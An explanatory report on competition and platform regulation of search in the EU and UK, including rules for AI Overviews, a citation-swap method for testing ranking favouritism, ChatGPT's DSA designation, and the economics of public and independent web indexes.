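The ban also creates a conflict between intermediaries and businesses that sell directly, which no design can fully remove. Equal treatment mainly protects booking sites, because they offer a service similar to Google's hotel comparison and an individual guesthouse does not. Rail, airline and hotel groups welcomed the decision but asked the Commission not to let compliance favour intermediaries over direct sellers, according to the European railways' association (CER, 2026).

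Calzada, Duch-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Who benefits from Google's SERP?*, studied Google's March 2024 redesign by comparing the change in traffic to affected websites with the change at unaffected ones, a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers could apply the same method to independent traffic data, rather than Google's figures, to study who gains from the September redesign.

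In July the Commission described Google's proposals for free shopping, hotel and flight results as "substantial progress", but when Google launched the new layout, the Commission had not said whether it complied. Google said in July that it was considering an appeal. The appeals it filed on 29 September, which Schwartz reported, concern the orders on search data and Android. By early December no appeal against the ranking decision had been publicly reported.

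### Whether the decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode

The July decision does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and talks are continuing.

The reasoning would easily apply to Google services inside an AI answer. If AI Mode showed Google's flight offers with prices and filters but gave Skyscanner only a link, the Commission could ask its three questions about those offers.

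Treating the AI Overview itself as a distinct service would be harder, because Google writes it from pages that its search engine has found, which looks much like search. The Commission also relied on the "any format" definition when it ruled that AI assistants could receive Google's search data, so it would be awkward to argue now that a written answer is not a search result. PPC Land reports that a Frankfurt court took a narrow view of what counts as a separate product when a surgeon sued Google over an AI Overview, though the court acknowledged that the question remains unresolved.

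### The British fair ranking requirement

The UK rules cover AI answers explicitly. The CMA imposed its fair ranking requirement on 17 June 2026, and it takes effect on 17 December. The requirement applies to the order of ordinary results, the sources shown in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and where Google places ordinary results relative to AI answers and other features.

Google must use objective and non-discriminatory criteria to rank search results and AI answers. It may not consider whether a publisher advertises with Google, has another contract with it, has opted out of AI features or has exercised legal rights against it. It must also apply the same criteria to its own services as to equivalent ones from other companies.

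The requirement is narrower than the European one in that Google may design a flights unit that contains only its own information, according to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*. Google has to justify where it puts the unit on the page, but not what the unit includes. The CMA has said it may consider separate measures for specialised search services.

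| | EU decision | UK requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own flights unit | Google must give similar services equal prominence or remove the unit's advantage | Google may keep it, but must place it by the same criteria as other results |
| Sources in AI Overviews and AI Mode | Under discussion | Covered |
| Advertising | Covers Google's paid product listings | Excluded |
| Advance notice of ranking changes | Not part of the decision | 15 or 30 business days |

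Google told the CMA that it needs time to learn how useful a new feature is before it can rank it fairly. The CMA agreed to suspend the equal-treatment rule for new features for up to six months, or longer with its approval. It refused Google's request to extend the exemption automatically to improvements to existing features. According to Press Gazette, Eilidh Wilson of the Professional Publishers Association said the exemption gave Google "too much room" while AI is rapidly changing how people find content. Her worry is reasonable, since readers could form new habits during those six months.

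Google must give 30 business days' notice of a change that publishers can act on, such as a new spam policy. It must give 15 business days' notice of a significant change that it can explain but that requires no specific action, such as the introduction of BERT, a language model that changed how Google interprets queries. Google does not have to announce minor improvements or reveal details that would help people manipulate its results.

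If at least 50 publishers complain within 30 business days about the effects of a change on a market, Google must pass the details to the CMA. Complaints that one site has simply fallen below another do not count. Because the CMA counts each brand separately, a media group with 50 titles could reach the threshold alone, while 50 guesthouses would have to coordinate their complaints. Publishers penalised manually by Google's staff should normally get a reply within 14 business days, and those removed from the index can use a separate dispute procedure.

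The requirement may be hard to enforce because the CMA did not define "objective". Respondents to the consultation, including Skyscanner and the ticket seller Trainline, wanted a clearer definition, and some suggested standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA replied in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the plain meaning was clear enough. It also dropped its plan for an initial independent audit, which Google had opposed, and will at first rely on Google's implementation plan and compliance reports. No respondent proposed a specific way to measure whether the requirement works.

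### How a regulator could test a changing answer

A regulator cannot judge an AI system from one answer because, as Chen and Koudas found, its sources change from run to run. A fairness test would therefore ask each question many times and calculate every source's share:

share of source s = citations of s in all runs ÷ citations of all sources in all runs

A large share of citations doesn't prove favouritism, because citations often cluster on a few dozen sites and some of those may be better. A test for favouritism has to separate the effect of a page's quality from the effect of who owns it.

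A regulator could test whether a page's owner affects how often a model cites it by swapping the owners' names and keeping the pages otherwise the same. Suppose the regulator gives the model three hotel pages, asks it for an answer 100 times, and finds that each answer cites two of the pages. It then repeats the test with Google's name on rival A's page and rival A's name on Google's.

| Text of the page | Citations with real names | Share | Citations after the swap | Share |
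|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's page | 90 | 45% | 62 | 31% |
| Rival A's page | 60 | 30% | 88 | 44% |
| Rival B's page | 50 | 25% | 50 | 25% |

When the names on the two texts were swapped, Google's text lost citations and the rival's gained them. The model was therefore responding mainly to the name rather than to the content of the pages.

The regulator would need many runs of each question to tell a real change from chance. Google's text appeared in 90 of the first 100 answers and 62 of the second 100, a drop of 28 percentage points with a margin of error of about 11. With ten runs in each set, the margin would be about 35 points, so the same drop could be chance. The regulator would also need many different questions, since 1,000 runs of one question about hotels would not show how questions about flights are answered.

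A test that swaps Google's name with a rival's can be unfair to Google if its name is a legitimate sign of reliability, so the rival should have a similar reputation. The test also misses bias at an earlier stage, when the software may never retrieve the rival's page. To check for that, the regulator would need records of the pages retrieved for each answer. Outsiders can repeat questions and count citations, but they cannot swap names inside AI Overviews or see those records. The CMA can demand information from Google and commission expert reports, so it could run the full test.

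### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act concerns harm to the public rather than fairness to competitors. Its strictest duties apply to search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their operators must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and threats to elections and public health. Disinformation can contribute to several of these. If a search engine ranked a false polling date first, its operator would have to consider how its ranking system had contributed to the risk.

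Google Search and Bing have had these duties since 2023. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, the Commission added ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot on the list, and the user figure OpenAI had reported was for ChatGPT search.

OpenAI has four months to assess and reduce the risks, and must disclose more about its advertising, algorithms and moderation decisions. The deadline is in January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

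Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect the Commission's supervision to settle many of the open questions over the coming months. One is how far the DSA's duties reach when ChatGPT answers from its training without searching, as it often does. A false polling date would be equally harmful whether or not ChatGPT had searched.

The Act does not stop OpenAI from favouring its own services in ChatGPT's answers. The European ban on self-preferencing covers only designated gatekeepers, and the British requirement covers only Google.

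### Whether ranking is protected opinion

Critics of ranking rules argue that no order of results is objectively correct, so every ranking expresses an opinion about which pages are useful. They say a government that dictates the order interferes with speech, much as it would by telling a newspaper what to put on its front page.

Some US courts have ruled that the First Amendment protects search rankings. In 2003 a federal judge in Oklahoma dismissed a lawsuit by Search King, a company whose PageRank score Google had lowered. The judge ruled that the score was a protected opinion. In 2014 a judge in New York dismissed a claim that the Chinese search engine Baidu had unlawfully kept pro-democracy writing out of its US results. A British-style ranking rule would probably face a First Amendment challenge in the United States. In Brussels, Google's main defence concerned the definition of a search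 engine.

Supporters of the rules can reply that free speech does not exempt a company from competition law. The US Supreme Court held this in 1945 when it ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency whose rules let members keep competitors out. The ban on self-preferencing covers how a company treats its own commercial services, not which opinions it promotes. Google also measures quality itself, using human raters. If its hotel listings score best on the measures it applies to everyone, it can still rank them first under the British requirement.

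The free-speech objection is stronger when a regulator decides what counts as a good result. A duty to reduce disinformation could come close to doing that if officials pressed a search engine to demote disputed claims. The CMA has tried to avoid the problem by saying that it will not second-guess the aims of Google's ranking policies. The drawback is that Google largely chooses the criteria by which the CMA will judge it.

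Because Google's model writes the generated answers, Google has a stronger free-speech argument for them but also finds it harder to avoid responsibility for their content. A Frankfurt court dismissed a surgeon's claim but confirmed that Google can be liable for false information in an AI Overview.

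## Independent and public search indexes

The rules on data sharing, publisher controls and ranking depend on Google carrying them out, and Google is fighting some of them in court. Building another search index does not require Google's cooperation, but it does require money, a crawler that websites will admit, and probably users, because records of how people use a search engine help improve its ranking. Public bodies, search companies and AI developers have started building indexes.

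### The case for a shared index

Dirk Lewandowski of Hamburg University of Applied Sciences proposed a public index in *Why we need an independent index of the Web* (2014) and set out a fuller design in *The Web is missing an essential part of infrastructure* (2019). The 2019 paper starts from the premise that no ranking is neutral. Many questions have several equally good sets of results, so each search engine offers only one possible view of the web. Lewandowski wants people to have many such views to choose from.

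He rejects the usual alternatives for the same reason. Regulators cannot make Google unbiased, because there is no correct ranking to measure it against. A publicly funded search engine would add only one more view. If Google opened its index, it would still decide what went into it. He therefore proposes that a public operator run the parts every search engine needs and leave the ranking to competitors.

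| Part | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler | Public operator | Fetches pages and keeps them current |
| Basic indexer | Public operator | Stores pages in a form that others can process quickly |
| Advanced indexer | Public operator, for services that want it | Adds information about what each page means |
| Usage data index | Public operator | Pools anonymised user data from services that share their own |
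| Ranking and results | Each service | Chooses pages and puts them in order |

Under this plan, the public crawler would, for example, fetch the Eigg ferry timetable once. A travel search engine could rank it first, an AI assistant could use it to support its answers, and neither would pay to crawl the web.

The plan shares the work that costs about the same whoever does it, but that work is less separate from ranking than the table suggests. No crawler can fetch everything, so the operator has to choose which pages to fetch and decide what counts as spam, and those choices limit every ranking built on the index.

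Lewandowski wants the European Union to pay for the index and an independent body to run it, perhaps a foundation or something like a public broadcaster. In the 2014 version of the proposal, user fees would also cover part of the cost.

### What OpenWebSearch.EU built

The EU funded a prototype open web index through OpenWebSearch.EU, a project of 14 organisations in seven countries that ran from September 2022 to 28 February 2026. The physics laboratory CERN, one of the partners, announced the pilot of the project's Open Web Index in *European project to make web search more open and ethical*. Academic, commercial and independent teams can download the index under a research licence.

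The most detailed figures come from *Building an Open Index of the Web on HPC Infrastructure* (2026) by Michael Granitzer, who coordinated the project. He reported that by February 2026 the index held about 10.7 billion documents from 75 million domains. English made up 38.9% of them, followed by German (7.2%), Spanish (6.4%), French (5.7%) and Russian (5.2%). Users can download part of the index by language, topic or date and build their own search on it. CERN has used it for internal search, and other teams have built a restaurant recommender and a search engine for information about disability.

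Granitzer acknowledged that the index is not yet a product, that nobody runs it around the clock, and that it had only 424 registered users in May 2026. He estimated that it would have to grow about 20-fold to match a commercial index. To match the 400 billion documents that Google's index held in 2020, a figure he also cites, it would have to grow about 37-fold.

The larger problem is that the grant has ended. In its *Policy Paper 2023* (2023), the project asked the EU and its member states to create and fund a permanent consortium. According to OpenWebSearch.EU's *42 months in the making* (2026), the partners were still looking for reliable funding in spring 2026 and had not settled the terms for commercial licences. A company can therefore experiment with the index but cannot yet rely on it for a product.

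The same article cites a study that projects a net benefit of about €4.5 billion over ten years. The study is weak evidence that an index would pay for itself, because one of the project's funded partners produced it and the total includes social benefits that are hard to price, such as European digital sovereignty.

### The commercial indexes

The French search engine Qwant and its German counterpart Ecosia have a joint venture that sells search results to developers, including AI companies, under the name staan. Ten Houten (2026) reports in *European search API staan fills gap left by Google and Microsoft* that the venture sees an opening because Microsoft closed its search API in 2025 and Google will close its Custom Search API on 1 January 2027. He adds that staan's index is still far from complete and that it lacks user data. Its owners have not given him a page count.

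The European Parliament made Qwant the default search engine on its office computers on 4 June 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Search just lost a key market to a rival*). Staff can switch back. The change reduces the Parliament's use of Google, but public reports do not show how many of Qwant's results come from its own index, so Microsoft may still select some of them.

Brave told the US court that it was the only American company besides Google and Microsoft able to produce all its results from its own index. Judge Mehta accepted this in 2025, although a year earlier he had found that only Google and Bing had full indexes. Brave has shown that a small company can answer every query from its own index, but the court record does not give the size of Brave's index or compare its results with Google's.

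AI developers are building indexes too. OpenAI regards its own as essential to accurate answers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025). The document, which gives the plaintiffs' side of the case, quotes OpenAI's Nick Turley as saying that uncommon sources are difficult because the company may not know they exist. According to the same document, Perplexity has its own index but gets ranking signals from firms that collect the results of Google and other engines. Perplexity can therefore store pages itself and still depend partly on Google's rankings.

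Newer companies sell indexes designed for AI systems. The venture capital firm a16z's *search wars episode 2* describes Exa, which runs 144 high-end Nvidia chips to build a database that software searches by meaning, and Parallel, which adds millions of pages a day. Ten Houten says the quality of both is often inconsistent, but he does not cite a test.

### Why Neeva closed

Two former Google employees, Sridhar Ramaswamy and Vivek Raghunathan, founded Neeva to sell search without advertising. At first it bought all its results from Bing. By 2022 it answered about 60% of queries with its own systems, according to the findings in *United States v. Google* (2024). It still bought results for the other 40%, which is also the largest share that the US judgment lets a Qualified Competitor take from Google in the first year.

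Neeva said in its closing post that it had a staff of 50. A magazine feature reproduced by Tripinfo (2023) reported that Neeva's crawler was processing about 200 million web addresses a day while the company moved away from Bing. Neeva launched AI answers with citations before Google or Microsoft did.

Neeva closed its search engine in June 2023 and was bought by the data company Snowflake. It had more than 600,000 users, most of whom paid nothing, according to Mezha.Media. The founders blamed the effort it takes to change a default and the trouble many people had telling a browser from a search engine. "Acquiring users has been really hard," they wrote in a post quoted in TechHQ's *AI in search*. Search Engine Land's *Neeva is shutting down its ads-free search engine* also lists the funding climate and the arrival of generative AI among their reasons.

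The account of Neeva's founders agrees with the evidence on defaults, though founders may prefer to blame distribution rather than their product. It also suggests that a public index alone would not have saved Neeva. A free index would have cut its costs, but people would still have had to find Neeva and change a setting.

### What an index costs

Nobody has published the number of pages it takes to answer common queries, but a Yahoo study from around 2010, cited by Lewandowski, gives some indication. It found that more than 80% of users' clicks went to only 10,000 domains, a tiny fraction of the roughly 273 million that existed at the end of 2024. But people can click only on what an engine shows them, and one domain can hold millions of pages. The remaining clicks are spread over the rest of the web, which is why the last fifth of queries takes so many more pages to answer.

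Storage is the easiest cost to estimate. In June 2026 Common Crawl stored 2.1 billion pages in 82.68 tebibytes of compressed files, or about 43 kilobytes per page. The Open Web Index takes up 45 terabytes, or about 4.2 kilobytes per document. The table shows estimates for larger collections based on these averages and an assumed crawling rate of 100 million pages a day, which is the Open Web Index's capacity.

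| Collection | Compressed copies of the pages | Search index | Time to fetch every page once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 billion documents (Open Web Index) | 0.5 petabytes | 45 terabytes | 107 days |
| 214 billion (20 times larger) | 9 petabytes | 0.9 petabytes | 6 years |
| 400 billion (Google in 2020) | 17 petabytes | 1.7 petabytes | 11 years |

Storing one copy of the largest collection would cost about $4 million a year, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte a month. Many companies and governments could afford that. Fetching the pages and keeping them current is much harder. Even at Neeva's rate of 200 million pages a day, one pass through 400 billion pages would take more than five years, and most of the timetables collected would be out of date by the end.

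A good crawler visits a ferry timetable often and an old parish newsletter rarely. Google uses its records of which pages people visit to decide how often to crawl each one. The a16z article describes a cheaper method, in which companies such as Tavily and Valyu train models to predict when a page needs to be crawled again.

Searching by meaning takes additional storage because the software needs a list of numbers for every document and often has to keep these lists in fast memory. The Open Web Index has them for 119 million documents, about 1% of its total, and they take up 884 gigabytes. At that rate, 400 billion documents would need about 3 petabytes. Granitzer reports tests in which compression greatly reduced the storage needed, sometimes with no measurable loss of quality, but the best method varied from model to model.

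Microsoft has invested nearly $100 billion in search over two decades, while Perplexity told the court that it built its index for $10 million. Microsoft's figure covers all of its work on search, and Perplexity's covers a single, presumably much smaller, index. Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo, who wanted the court to order data sharing, testified that half a dozen companies had tried to match Google's scale and gone out of business.

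Whether a company can afford its own index depends as much on its number of users as on the index's total cost. A $10 million index would cost about $17 per user spread over Neeva's 600,000 users, but less than a cent per user spread over ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. The largest AI developers are therefore best placed to pay for a new index.

Some websites admit only Google's and Microsoft's crawlers, so even a well-funded independent index cannot crawl every page. Sites would have more reason to admit a shared public crawler, because doing so would let them reach every service using the index. However, a site willing to appear in search results but not to supply AI companies would need a way to tell the operator, and the operator would have to enforce that choice.

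### Whether grounding needs a smaller index

A small index might be enough for an AI assistant, which reads only a few pages per question and can search again if the first results are poor. Granitzer's tests on collections of up to 100 million passages are consistent with this, because search by meaning tended to get worse as the collections grew more complex. A small, well-chosen collection has fewer misleading pages to retrieve. However, John Giannandrea, Google's former head of search, testified that, in general, an index with more sites is better.

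How well a search index serves an AI assistant depends on which questions the assistant sends to it. Suppose people ask an assistant 80 common questions and 20 rare ones. It answers 60 of the common questions from memory and searches for the remaining 20, along with all 20 rare ones. If its index covers every common question and no rare ones, it will find good pages for only half of its 40 searches. A search engine with the same index would find good pages for 80 of the 100 questions. The assistant would also answer 80 questions well, but 60 of those answers would come from memory.

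A failed search can also do more damage in an assistant. Someone who sees ten poor links knows to try again, but an assistant may confidently present outdated information, such as last winter's timetable, as current.

A general assistant therefore probably needs an index nearly as broad as a search engine's, especially for rare and recent subjects. Navigational queries make up nearly 12% of Google's total, but leaving them out would save little space because they mostly need home pages. A specialised assistant needs a much smaller index. For example, an assistant that answers questions about CERN's own documents can ignore almost the whole web. The Open Web Index is already useful for specialised assistants like this.

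### Ranking without users

The most serious objection to a new index is that it would start without records of what people search for and click. In the Cliqz experiment, a small engine's results were much worse than Google's for all but the most popular queries, which suggests that these records matter a lot. No comparable public test of staan, Brave or the Open Web Index appears to exist.

Lewandowski's answer is to pool usage data. Ten small search engines that shared their records would learn faster than any of them alone, though he claims only that this would lessen the problem. The pool would also start with very little data, since the Open Web Index has only 424 registered users.

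The EU order on Google's search data could help staan more than the public Open Web Index. Qwant and Ecosia run search engines, so they can apply for the records and use them to improve the results they sell. The Open Web Index probably could not qualify, because it has no search engine with 50,000 monthly users. Qwant could not pass the records on either, because the contracts forbid it. A public index would have to collect its own user data or qualify under a different rule.

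Researchers could test each index with questions whose best page they already know. They would first check whether the index contains the page, then how high the engine ranks it. A missing page means the index needs more crawling, while a low rank suggests that the engine lacks user data or is poorly engineered. Anyone can download the Open Web Index, which makes the first check easy.

### Public control

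A public operator might run an index badly. Search has to work at all hours, but the Open Web Index depends on several research centres whose main job is something else. A permanent body with its own engineers would solve some of these problems, but governments have not yet agreed to fund one.

A shared index might also come under pressure to exclude pages. If officials persuade its operator to remove a page, every service built on the index could lose it at once, whereas people may still find a page through Bing after officials persuade Google to remove it. Lewandowski's independent foundation is meant to prevent such pressure from succeeding, but the project's policy paper also asks for democratic control, and elected politicians can more easily influence a body that answers to them.

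An open index gives some protection against the removal of pages. Outsiders could compare it with their own crawls and notice what had disappeared, which they cannot do with Google's. A service could also add the missing pages itself, since the Open Web Index already lets people build local indexes from their own data. These safeguards work best for pages that somebody is looking for, because few people would notice the removal of an obscure one.

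### Whether more indexes bring more variety

Several indexes might still lead people to the same popular sites. If most clicks go to 10,000 domains, every company will crawl those first, and rankings trained on clicks will also favour them. Pooled user data could strengthen this tendency, because all the services would train their rankings on the same records.

The studies of AI citations support part of this worry. Different assistants mostly cite different pages, but each relies heavily on a few dozen sites.

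Ten different rankings could bring some variety, even if they all drew on one index. Lewandowski adds that search-engine optimisation gains influence as more people rely on a single engine.

It would still matter which pages the crawler fetches. If a shared crawler followed links from well-known sites, the community page on Eigg that nobody links to would be missing from all ten engines. A team funded by OpenWebSearch.EU used a language model to choose which pages to crawl, and the project reports that this worked better than link-based methods. A public operator could also reserve part of its crawl for small sites and less common languages, which a company funded by advertising has less reason to do.
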